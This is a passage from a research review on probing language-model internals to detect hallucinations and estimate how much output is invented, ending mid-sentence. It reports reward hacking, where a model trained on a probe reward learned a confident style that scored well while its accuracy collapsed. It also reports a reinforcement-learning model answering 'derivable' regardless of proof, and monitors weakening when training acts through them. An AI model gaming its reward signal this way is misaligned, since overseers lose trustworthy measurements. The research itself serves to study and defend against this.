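| Model and test set | Non-linear, appended word | Best linear, appended word | Non-linear, ordinary labels |
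|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PopQA | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The new labels helped in five of the six tests. On TriviaQA itself, the ordinary probes did better for Gemma and Llama, as we would expect if they had learned cues specific to that dataset. But the two kinds of probe also used different tokens, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

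The non-linear probes' higher scores are harder to interpret. Suppose 70% of long answers are wrong. A probe could treat "True" as incorrect and "False" as correct after every long answer, and it would be right about 70% of those cases without any information about the facts. A non-linear probe can combine length and the appended word in this way, but a linear probe can't unless the model has already combined them. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their non-linear probes may do something similar. The linear probes' lower scores are therefore better evidence that the models themselves represent whether the appended word fits the answer.

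The probes failed in two cases. With Qwen on PopQA, the non-linear probe was barely better than guessing. Labeling errors may partly explain this, because models often asked for clarification about PopQA's ambiguous names, and the automatic check counted that as a wrong answer. When the researchers applied the probes at the end of an answer with no word appended, the non-linear probe still reached 0.70 for Gemma, but it was not significantly better than chance for Llama or Qwen, even on TriviaQA.

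The signal for obscure subjects also seems more spread out. When the researchers compressed Gemma's hidden states from 2,304 numbers to 16 and retrained the probe, it kept three quarters of its advantage over guessing on HaluEval but lost all of it on PopQA. A probe that seems adequate on familiar questions may therefore miss information it needs for rare ones.

### Rankings that change with the task

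*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. Eight detectors read internal activations, and the others use only the model's text or token probabilities. The main results cover four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels. The table shows the best detector of each kind for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Best internal detector | Best other detector |
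|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.82 (PRISM) | 0.76 (perplexity) |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.80 (PRISM) | 0.73 (self-evaluation) |
| Summaries | 0.68 (PRISM) | 0.64 (SelfCheckGPT) |
| Mathematics | 0.84 (MIND) | 0.81 (SelfCheckGPT) |
| Science | 0.81 (PRISM) | 0.74 (SelfCheckGPT) |
| Code | 0.72 (EigenScore) | 0.71 (length-normalised entropy) |
| Calls to software tools | 0.93 (SAPLMA) | 0.83 (perplexity) |
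| Multilingual questions | 0.73 (MIND) | 0.74 (SelfCheckGPT) |

PRISM and MIND are both trained on hidden states, but only PRISM uses labelled answers. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states vary across sampled answers. In self-evaluation, the model classifies its own answer as true or false.

An internal detector scores highest in most rows, but it isn't always the same one, and the ranking changes with the model. On summaries by the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.70 and the best internal detector scored 0.62. Averaged over all the datasets for that model, internal detectors, text-only detectors and probability-based detectors all scored about 0.66. Access to activations raises the best score more than the typical score, because some internal detectors are weak.

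These results don't show whether a detector would transfer. Li and colleagues split each dataset into training, validation and test parts, so they trained and tested each probe on examples from the same dataset. SAPLMA's 0.93 on tool calls could partly come from learning which tools or requests tend to cause errors. Detectors that need no training can't learn such patterns, so the comparison favours trained probes.

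### From English to other languages

Translating a question changes its wording and tokens but can leave the fact in question the same. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) translated questions about capitals, countries and official languages from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They added multiple-choice questions from an existing multilingual test, and tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

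The models answered 77% of the English questions about capitals correctly on average, and their accuracy fell by about two thirds in Bengali and Urdu. When a probe was trained and tested in the same language, its average AUROC was 0.79 in English and only 6% lower in Bengali and 11% lower in Urdu. A probe can therefore have a similar AUROC in two languages even when the models' accuracy differs greatly between them.

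Training on English alone worked badly. For a probe on attention outputs, the average AUROC on questions about capitals fell by about a third in Urdu, to little better than guessing. Training on all five languages together raised it to 0.67, close to the 0.70 from training on Urdu alone. Either the signal takes a different form in each language, or the probe learns other cues that vary by language.

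The good scores within a language may depend on shortcuts. Datta and colleagues split the questions at random, so places from the same region could appear in both training and test data, and a probe could score well by learning which regions the model often gets wrong. The automatic labels were also less reliable outside English, matching human judgement in just over 88% of the cases checked, compared with more than 95% in English.

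### Reasoning models, large models and closed ones

Choosing where to read a signal is harder in models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes Qwen3 models that answered some TriviaQA questions correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it. The study suggests that long reasoning about an uncertain fact can lead a model to confuse entities or make unsupported associations. A probe at the end of the question might then correctly detect a stored fact even though the final answer is wrong.

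*Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) finds that many reasoning steps contain little information about whether the answer is right and can obscure more informative ones. Filtering out the uninformative steps improved detection on TruthfulQA by up to 18.7%.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested SAPLMA on two models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, it scored 0.79 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.87 for the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.82 to 0.94 for ten other models. Reasoning doesn't seem to remove the signal, but these figures call for caution because a baseline that compared only the texts scored 0.77 on HaluBench, and the paper is inconsistent in places. For example, its text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods on RAGTruth, but its results include a score of 0.78.

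The evidence for transfer is therefore narrow. Bhandari and colleagues' positive result comes from models with at most 3 billion parameters answering short factual questions. Most tests on models of about 70 billion parameters use the same dataset for training and testing. For long texts, the best evidence is still Obeso and colleagues' work on five open models. None of these studies tests whether a probe transfers within a leading commercial model.

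Outsiders can't run such a test on closed models, because the companies that sell access to them return text and sometimes token probabilities, but not activations. Anthropic's researchers could trace features in Claude 3.5 Haiku only because the company has the weights. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which follows hidden states through long reasoning, lists the need for a model's internal states as a limitation of its method.

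Someone who can't read a closed model's activations can feed its text to an open model and read that model's activations instead. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) reports that a second model, even a smaller one, can locate the start of a hallucination at least as well as the model that wrote it. This is encouraging for finding errors but less helpful for measuring recall, because the second model may lack a fact that the closed model recalled.

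### What to demand of a reported AUROC

Researchers should at least test a probe on topics that were not in its training data. If they trained it on questions about scientists and athletes, they should test it on, for example, films or court cases, and word the questions differently. The Polish study found that even a change from "What is" to "Who is" could weaken a probe. Researchers should also report the AUROC for each task separately, because the combined AUROC can be high even when the AUROC for every task is poor.

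The report should include a popularity baseline computed without the model. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, Wikipedia page views did almost as well as the best probe on unassociated errors, so a high AUROC without such a baseline may show little more than that the probe is sensitive to fame.

People need to check the labels on a few hundred answers and state what they count as an error. They should report correct answers labelled wrong separately from wrong answers labelled correct, because the two mistakes shift the measured share of wrong answers in opposite directions. Checking whether answers are correct won't identify lucky guesses, so a claim about recall needs separate evidence that the model recalled the answer.

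Results should also be reported separately for different types of error. Hu and colleagues tested detectors on Llama-3.1-8B's answers about pairs of similar scientists. They used only questions for which the model knew the relevant fact about each scientist. The best internal detector scored 0.73, SAPLMA 0.67 and semantic entropy 0.52. Even a checker given both scientists' profiles scored only 0.72.

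An average score can hide such weak spots. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones, as Cheang and colleagues' separately trained probes did. If 84% of the errors are unassociated, as in their data, the overall AUROC is 0.89. If 84% are associated instead, the same probe's overall AUROC is 0.73.

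## Can the signals be changed by prompting, steering or training?

A probe may pass all these tests, but only on one version of a model in one kind of conversation. Users can prompt the model into other kinds of conversation, researchers can steer its activations, and developers usually keep training it. Any of these can change the probe's reading while the facts in the weights stay the same, which shifts the estimated share of recalled output for no good reason. They can also change what the model writes without changing the reading, so that the estimate describes stored facts the model has stopped using. If the reading and the answers change together, the estimate may still be sound, but only if both changed because recall changed.

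### Readings that change while the weights stay fixed

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the stored facts stay the same. But Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found large changes in a reading of factuality in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They replayed two pre-written conversations to a Gemma model as though it had taken part in them. Both involved role-play or attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The reading stayed about the same on general factual questions, but on questions tied to the conversation it reversed and was lower for the factual answers.

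The direction may track what fits the conversation so far, which in most texts is also true. Whatever the reason, a detector tested only on plain questions could still work on general facts in such a conversation but fail on the subject being discussed.

Steering changes the reading by simple addition. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka reused the famous, obscure and invented athletes from his Bielik study and recorded the hidden states of Gemma-4-12B at layer 30. He subtracted the average for the obscure and invented athletes from the average for the famous ones, and scaled the result to a length of 1 to get a familiarity direction d. While the model answered, he added a multiple of d at every token:

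new state = h + α × rms(h) × d

Here rms(h) is the length of the hidden state h divided by the square root of 3,840, the number of entries in h. An α of 8 therefore adds a vector about 13% as long as the hidden state, and an α of 24 adds one about 39% as long. Ferrando and colleagues had to add a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector to change refusals in Gemma 2. The table shows how often Gemma 4 refused to answer.

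| Athletes | No steering | Towards familiar (α = 8) | Towards unfamiliar (α = −24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

When steered towards familiarity, the model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Steering with random vectors of the same length never produced a refusal and often garbled the text, so the effect depends on the direction of steering.

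Brzezinka also found a separate direction at layer 44 by comparing the unfamiliar athletes that the model refused to discuss with those it described. Pushing away from refusal along this direction cut refusals about unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%. Pushing towards refusal hardly raised that rate, and had no effect on famous athletes. Steering at layer 44 changed the model's behaviour but couldn't alter the familiarity reading at the same token, because that reading is taken earlier, at layer 30.

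Refusals are therefore a poor measure of recall. In this experiment the refusal rate went from 0% to 100% although no facts were added or removed. Refusal rates also vary between models and topics without steering. Gemma 4 refused 52% to 64% of the time when asked about people but only 3% when asked about cities. Qwen3-14B refused none of 1,600 requests, so counting every answer as recalled would put its recalled share at 100%, yet it gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of 240 real entities.

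The steering result comes from one model and one topic, and Brzezinka tested the directions on the same athletes he had used to find them. The result also doesn't show that the model's ordinary refusals depend on familiarity alone. Among unfamiliar athletes, the familiarity reading barely predicted which ones Gemma would refuse to discuss (AUROC of about 0.6), while late layers predicted this much better (0.96 to 0.98).

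### Answers that change while the reading holds

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can stop a model from admitting ignorance. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, after which it tended to invent answers to unanswerable questions. But linear probes fitted on the original model still separated answerable from unanswerable questions in the fine-tuned one. About 60 steps of training on examples of admitting ignorance restored much of that behaviour.

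Shi and colleagues also undid part of the damage by returning selected weights to their earlier values. The model then refused questions about non-existent concepts 36 percentage points more often than answerable ones, up from 14, and its accuracy on HotpotQA stayed near 30%. This is weaker evidence than the probes that the ability survived fine-tuning, because putting old weights back could also restore an ability that fine-tuning had destroyed. The probe test is limited too, because its unanswerable questions rest on false premises, and spotting a false premise is different from detecting that a fact is missing from the weights.

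Training can also improve a model's answers without changing how well probes can read its internals. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes perfectly decoded the truth of negated statements in the original OLMo 2 and Apertus models. OLMo's answers only weakly reflected this information, and Apertus tended to judge true statements false and false ones true. Fine-tuning corrected both models' answers, while the probes' accuracy remained perfect.

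A probe can also still rank examples correctly after its cut-off stops working. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show this in *Honesty Is a Race* using reinforcement learning, which gives each of a model's sampled answers a score (the reward) and makes high-scoring answers more likely. They gave a model with 3 billion parameters a list of facts and rules and asked whether a certain conclusion followed. Answering "derivable" earned a reward even without a valid proof, while answering "underivable" earned one only if the model correctly listed everything that did follow. When the reward for "underivable" was too small, the model ended up answering "derivable" almost every time.

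Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe before this training. In the ten models that collapsed this way, it still ranked derivable problems above underivable ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But the underivable problems' scores had risen so much that the original cut-off classed 55% to 98% of them as derivable. If half of a set of problems were underivable and the probe made no other mistakes, its estimate of the underivable share would be between 1% and 23% instead of 50%. These are logic problems, not recalled facts, but the same shift would ruin an estimate of how much a model made up, and reporting only the AUROC would hide the error.

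Choosing a new cut-off requires newly labelled answers, which should all come from the retrained model. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) finds that even fine-tuning on unrelated data leaves a strong linear trace in the activations. A probe trained to distinguish an original model's honest answers from a fine-tuned model's wrong ones may therefore detect only the fine-tuning. The direction in that study also failed on paraphrases of the same questions.

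### New facts that block old ones

Fine-tuning can also weaken recall itself. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, field of study and university. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them, then trained it to answer questions about half of those 2,000 and tested it on the other half. In four further versions, they replaced the training questions about one attribute with questions about the 1,000 people whose biographies the model had not been trained on.

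The table gives the accuracy on the test people, whose biographies the model had learned in every version.

| Attribute | All training facts known | New facts for this attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Year of death | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Field of study | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy on real questions from Wikidata also fell, from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. Dang and colleagues saw the same trends when they trained on real facts.

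They then measured how much attention the model paid to the person's name as it began to state the fact. Both this attention and accuracy fell as the share of new facts rose. A plausible reason is that the name does little to help predict an answer the weights don't hold, so training rewards the model for relying on the rest of the question. A model that attends less to the name should also extract less information from it.

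When Dang and colleagues forced the attention layers to keep their outputs close to the original ones, the model lost much less accuracy on the affected attribute and on the Wikidata questions. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to the names fell even further under this constraint, so the amount of attention can't fully explain the loss of accuracy.

The old facts seem to survive the training. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model first on new facts only, then on known facts, which made up a fifth of the total. Accuracy was close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, and higher than when they shuffled the same examples together. None of the people in the test appeared in these final examples, so the model can't have relearned their birth years or universities from them.

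Dang and colleagues did not test probes, but their results suggest that one fitted before the new training would probably overstate recall if it reads stored facts at the name. It would keep scoring these people as known while the model's accuracy halved. Gottesman and Geva saw this happen with KEEN. A measure of attention to the name would have fallen along with the accuracy. Developers would need to recheck a probe on new answers after each round of training.

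### A probe as the reward

Some developers now use probes to guide training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) describe reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), which they developed at the interpretability company Goodfire to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT. They used probes to save money. They estimate that over the first 300 training steps, having Gemini 2.5 Pro fact-check the model's work with web search would have cost about $344,000, while using the probes cost about $3,800.

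Gemini still supplied the labels on which they trained the probes. The pipeline then works as follows.

1. The model writes a long answer to a factual question, and one probe marks the spans that make a checkable claim.
2. Another probe estimates how likely each claim is to be a hallucination.
3. If the estimate is high enough, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes out its response.
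4. A further probe grades the response. There is one such probe for retractions and one for corrections. The reward is its score multiplied by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic.

The probes that set the reward read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma model as it processes text written by the model in training. The model in training therefore can't raise its reward just by rearranging its own activations, and has to write text that the probes score as a good correction. Like the probes that worked on other models' text, these probes can't show how the model that wrote a claim arrived at it.

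Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations, as graded by Gemini, but this figure is for the trained model and its probes together. For every 100 hallucinated claims the original model would write, the trained model alone writes about 90. Inserting corrections and retractions into the text as the model writes prevents about 35 more, because later claims no longer build on early errors and the model seems to become more careful. Another 13 are written but then corrected or retracted, which leaves 42. For each flagged claim, the system samples 32 responses and uses the probes to choose one. With the same kind of monitoring and insertions but no training, the original model produces about 31% fewer hallucinations.

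When a model corrects itself within a text, anyone measuring the share of invented claims also has to decide whether to count the original error. In one example, the model credits Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles and then adds that he won seven.

### Does the probe still work afterwards?

The paper gives two kinds of evidence that the monitor still works after training. The probes that find and classify claims were never used as a reward, and they were run on the trained model's own activations. With corrections inserted, 85% of the claims these probes flagged were hallucinations, and the probes caught 56% of all hallucinations. These figures describe only the trained model, so they can't show whether training weakened the monitor. Counting flags would give only about two thirds of the true number of hallucinations, since 0.56 / 0.85 = 0.66.

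The other evidence concerns the reward probes, which the training might have damaged more. Prasad and colleagues used them to pick the best of 32 responses, and the rate of successful corrections and retractions was nearly the same whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained model. This comparison covers a single training run. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's shorter account of the work, concludes that it was far easier for the model to change its behaviour than its representations.

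Reading a frozen copy probably matters. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), a team that includes several of the same researchers, found in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the original detector became much worse when training could adjust the model's weights directly through the probe's score, even where the unwanted behaviour went away. A newly fitted linear probe could read the concept again, so training had moved the information without erasing it.

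### When the score rises and accuracy falls

In a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that a probe failed when used as a training reward. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers into an equation with a given result. A program can check every answer exactly. The probe read the activations at the end of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

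They then made the probe's score the only reward. Over 100 training steps, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the score from the exact checker fell from 0.57 to 0.32. On test problems, the share of first answers that were right fell from 55% to 24%. A second run, which began from a less trained starting point, ended at 7%.

The probe had evidently learned the style of right answers as well as their correctness. In its training data, right answers more often contained phrases such as "step by step" and "this works". After the second run, every answer had at least three such features, compared with 15% of answers from a model trained with the exact checker. One answer after the second run was (62 − 58) × (89 − 68) for a target of 25, but this equals 84.

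This is the general problem with optimising a proxy, a measurement that stands in for the thing we want. Suppose a confident style appears in 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A detector that scores only style then has an AUROC of 0.70. If training rewards the style until every answer has it, the average score reaches its maximum and the AUROC drops to 0.50, even if the model gets no more answers right. A high AUROC before training can't rule this out, because it was measured only on the model's earlier answers. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which also takes its reward from a probe on a frozen model, similarly reports that a probe's accuracy and calibration were not enough to judge whether training would succeed.

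The two projects differ in too many ways to say why one worked and the other failed. Yeung and Ramaswamy also read the reward from a separate copy, but they regularly replaced it with the latest version of the model. A permanently frozen copy might not have prevented the failure, because the model raised its score through the text it wrote, which a frozen copy would also read. RLFR's reward covered only responses to flagged claims and included ratings for legibility and relevance. When Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, so that a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, accuracy did not collapse. Their failed runs involved one tiny model and one kind of puzzle, so they are weak evidence of how often larger models would fail on facts.

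Developers can detect such a failure only with fact-checks that don't rely on the probe. They could check a random sample of the model's claims against sources at regular points in training, including claims that the probe accepts. If the probe's estimate of false claims falls but the share found false by the fact-checks doesn't, the model has learned to exploit the probe. In the Stanford project, the checker ran throughout training, and the gap became clear between steps 30 and 40. Prasad and colleagues checked some labels by hand, but Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the results. A different grader could show whether the model had learned to make errors that Gemini overlooks.

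It takes a large sample to distinguish a small improvement from chance. For a drop in false claims from 20% to 18% to reach two standard errors, a developer would have to check about 3,000 independent claims from each version of the model. Even then, the checks would show only that a larger share of the claims were true. The trained Gemma model made about as many claims per answer as the original, 63.4 against 63.6, so it didn't cut its errors by writing less. But it could have cut them either by recalling more facts or by replacing obscure details with safer ones.

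## How would detector scores be turned into a ratio?

Even a detector that stays reliable after training only scores each piece of text. Turning those scores into a ratio takes six steps.

1. Choose the unit to count: tokens, entities (such as names, dates and numbers), claims or whole answers.
2. Score every unit.
3. Calibrate the scores, so that about 30% of the units scored 0.3 really are false, for example.
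4. Average the calibrated scores, or count the units above a cut-off.
5. Correct the result for the detector's errors.
6. State how uncertain the result is.

Nearly all available labels mark whether a claim is true, so in practice these steps give the share of claims that are false. Finding the share that are made up would require labels that mark whether the model recalled each claim.

### What to count

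A model might write this passage: "Ida Holm was a chemist. She was born in Bergen in 1931 and studied in Oslo. In 1958 she published *The Slow Oxidation of Copper Ores in Northern Coastal Climates*." The passage has 30 tokens, if each word counts as one, and six entities, including her name. It makes four claims, if her place and year of birth count as one claim and the book and its date as another. The table gives the invented share if the model recalled everything except one detail.

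| Unit | Only "1931" is invented | Only the title is invented |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 3% | 33% |
| Entities | 17% | 17% |
| Claims | 25% | 25% |
| Answers | 100% | 100% |

Counting words gives the title more weight than the year, although each is one detail. If we count claims instead, the ratio depends on how finely we divide them. If the place and year of birth are separate claims, and so are the book and its date, the passage makes six claims. An invented year then makes one of the six false, but an invented title makes two false, because a book that doesn't exist can't have been published in 1958.

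In real data, the hallucinated share also depends on whether answers or tokens are counted. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) uses the test set of RAGTruth, where models respond to supplied material. Of its 2,700 answers, 943 (35%) contain a hallucination, but only about 4% of the tokens are hallucinated.

The detector's error rates must refer to the same unit as the share. Itkin's answers are about 120 tokens long. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of sound tokens, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one token in 70% of the answers that contain no error, so its false positive rate is 1% for tokens but 70% for answers. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines AI judges of customer-service-style transactions, combines a detection rate for patterns of error with a flagged share for single turns of conversation. It acknowledges this mismatch and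 therefore treats the corrected figure as a rough illustration.

Averaging over several texts also requires choosing whether to give equal weight to each claim or to each text. If a model invents five of the 10 claims in one biography and four of the 40 in another, it has invented 18% of all the claims, but the average of the two biographies' shares is 30%.

### Why counting flags gives the wrong share

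A detector misses some false claims and flags some true ones. The share it flags is therefore

flagged share = detection rate × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Here the true share is the proportion of claims that are false. Missed errors and false alarms cancel out only by chance. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* tested three AI judges on 2,675 RAGTruth answers, 35% of which contained an error. All three had a balanced accuracy of about 82.6%, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of error-free answers left unflagged. The last column is calculated with the formula.

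| Judge | Errors missed | Sound answers flagged | Share of all answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 26% |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 37% |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 52% |

One researcher who counted flags would report that a quarter of the answers contain errors, and another, using an equally accurate judge, would report that half do.

Solving the formula for the true share gives the correction:

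true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

If no claims were false, the flagged share would equal the false positive rate, and if all were false, it would equal the detection rate. The correction estimates the share of false claims from where the observed flagged share falls between these two rates. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening for disease.

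*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant women and girls, of whom 5.3% tested positive. An earlier study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and wrongly gave a positive result to one of 32 uninfected people, or 3.1%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is larger than the estimate mainly because the false positive rate was estimated from only 32 people. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula for AI models that grade other models' answers.

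### A worked correction

Obeso and colleagues measured the miss rate and false-positive rate of the Claude-based labeller that supplied the training data for their probes. They had a model reword passages from Wikipedia and insert 904 errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations. The labeller found 729 of them, or 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

If the labeller flags 30% of the entities in a new text, the corrected share is

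(0.30 − 0.158) / (0.806 − 0.158) = 0.142 / 0.648 = 22%

The labeller would flag about 16% of a text without any errors, so if it flags 20%, the corrected share is only 6.5%. If it flagged 1.5 times as much, the corrected share would be more than three times as high.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true share. With this labeller's error rates, counting flags overstates the share of false entities when the true share is below 45% and understates it above 45%.

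The audit also has a complication that changes the answer. Whenever the labeller listed a span that overlapped a planted error, it gave the correct label, so all 175 misses were errors it never listed. The detection rate of 80.6% therefore applies only if the flagged share covers every entity in the text, including those the labeller skipped. If we count flags among listed entities only, the detection rate is 100%, and a flagged share of 30% implies

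(0.30 − 0.158) / (1 − 0.158) = 17%

That describes the listed entities. It describes the whole text only if the labeller skips true and false entities at the same rate, and the audit doesn't report how many true ones the labeller skipped.

Obeso and colleagues also had a person check 50 labelled spans from real responses, and 84% of the labels matched. That agreement is reassuring, but it can't replace the two error rates because it doesn't separate misses from false alarms and covers only entities that the labeller listed. They warn that text based on Wikipedia is probably easier to check than a model's own mistakes.

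These are the labeller's error rates, and a probe trained on its labels makes further errors. For example, the linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B can catch 65% of the entities labelled false while flagging 10% of those labelled sound. If the probe flags 25% of the entities, the labeller would have flagged about (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.65 − 0.10) = 27%. Correcting this for the labeller's errors, with the detection rate for all entities, gives about 18%, so the first correction alone would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

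### When the error rates are uncertain or wrong

Dividing by a number below one magnifies every error in the numerator. Suppose the labeller flags 30% of 1,000 independent entities. The 95% margin of error on that share is 2.8 percentage points. If the false positive rate was estimated from 200 sound entities, the margin on the corrected share of 22% would be about 7.6 points. Analysing more text would barely narrow that margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from the error rates.

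With very few labels, the correction can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measures how often models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For its film catalogue, one of the two error rates was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected shares fell below zero. The formula also fails when a detector flags nothing. In one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five*, people confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic judge flagged none, so the corrected share could not be above zero.

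A share is especially hard to measure when it is small. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. As models make fewer errors, detectors need lower false positive rates to measure how many remain.

The margin also depends on how the claims cluster. Invented claims tend to come in runs, so 1,000 claims from 20 biographies contain less information than 1,000 claims from different texts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles the same problem in reviews of 82 scientific papers. It draws whole papers at random 10,000 times, redraws the classifier's error rates each time, and recalculates the corrected share. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Someone measuring invented claims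 could draw whole biographies in the same way.

These intervals all assume that the error rates are right for the text in question. If the labeller's false positive rate rises from 15.8% to 25% on a new topic, perhaps because web searches find less about it, a flagged share of 30% implies a true share of 9% instead of 22%.

Changes of this size do occur. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two models answer multiple-choice questions and measured a judge's detection rate minus its false positive rate, which is the denominator of the correction. (The judge was detecting right answers rather than wrong ones, but the difference is the same either way.) For the judge Mistral Large, the difference was 0.52 on Qwen 2.5's mathematics answers, 0.38 on its biology answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's biology answers. At 0.09, the correction multiplies any error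 in the numerator by 11. In one biology comparison, using the judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct both models' scores made the less accurate model look clearly better. In some of Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison is further from the truth than the raw one.

### Adding up probabilities

Averaging the scores needs no cut-off. If a detector gives four claims probabilities of being false of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, it predicts 1.6 false claims out of four, or 40%. This works only if the scores are calibrated, and raw scores often aren't. In *HalluScan*, the answers that one detector rated safest had an average hallucination score of 0.07, but 36% of them contained hallucinations. The answers it rated most suspicious had an average score of 0.43, and 73% of them contained hallucinations.

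Researchers can recalibrate the scores using labelled examples, but the result depends on how common false claims are in those examples. For example, a detector might catch 80% of false claims and wrongly flag 20% of true ones. If researchers calibrate it on 1,000 claims, 200 of them false, it flags 160 false claims and 160 true ones, so a flagged claim has a 50% chance of being false. Of the 680 unflagged claims, 40 are false, or about 6%.

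Now apply these probabilities to a harder topic on which half of the claims are false. The detector makes mistakes at the same rates, so it flags 400 of the 500 false claims and 100 of the 500 true ones. Averaging the calibrated probabilities gives

(500 × 0.50 + 500 × 0.06) / 1,000 = 28%

The true share is 50%. The estimate is too low because the probabilities are still based on only a fifth of claims being false. The share of false claims can differ far more than this between topics. *HalluScan* found hallucinations in 2.5% of answers to common-sense questions and 93% of answers to scientific ones.

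*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast classifiers that return a probability for each label, describes how to adjust for such a shift. Odds are the probability that a claim is false divided by the probability that it is true, and the adjustment multiplies them by a constant:

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

In the example, the base rate rises from 20% to 50%, so its odds rise from 0.25 to 1 and we must multiply every claim's odds by four. A flagged claim's probability then rises from 50% to 80% and an unflagged one's from 6% to 20%, which brings the average over all claims to the correct 50%. But this adjustment requires the new base rate, which is what we are trying to measure. We can instead start with the unadjusted average of 28%, use it as the base rate to adjust the probabilities, average them again, and repeat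 until the result stops changing. Here the result is 50%, the same as the Rogan-Gladen correction gives, (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20).

Both methods assume that the labelled examples and the new data differ only in their share of false claims. Lee and colleagues simulated this case, holding a judge's error rates fixed while the share of correct answers changed. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but an estimate based on calibrated probabilities became biased. If the error rates change too, as they did for Fiedler's judges, labels from other data can't correct either method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites work in which as few as 50 labelled examples from the new data restored most of the lost calibration.

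### Checking a few claims from the text itself

If people have to check some claims from the new text anyway, they could just report the share they find false. Lee and colleagues worked out when it is better to use those checks to measure a detector's error rates and then run the detector on an unlimited amount of text. A detector that is equally accurate on true and false claims has to be right more than about 85% of the time for this to be better. In their tests on human preferences between chatbots, none of seven AI judges was accurate enough.

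The linear probe doesn't qualify either. If the true share is 22% and 200 claims are checked, correcting the probe's estimate for its error rates (65% detected, 10% wrongly flagged) gives a margin of error of almost nine percentage points, compared with 5.7 from the checks alone.

A better method uses the same checks to correct the average score directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the share as

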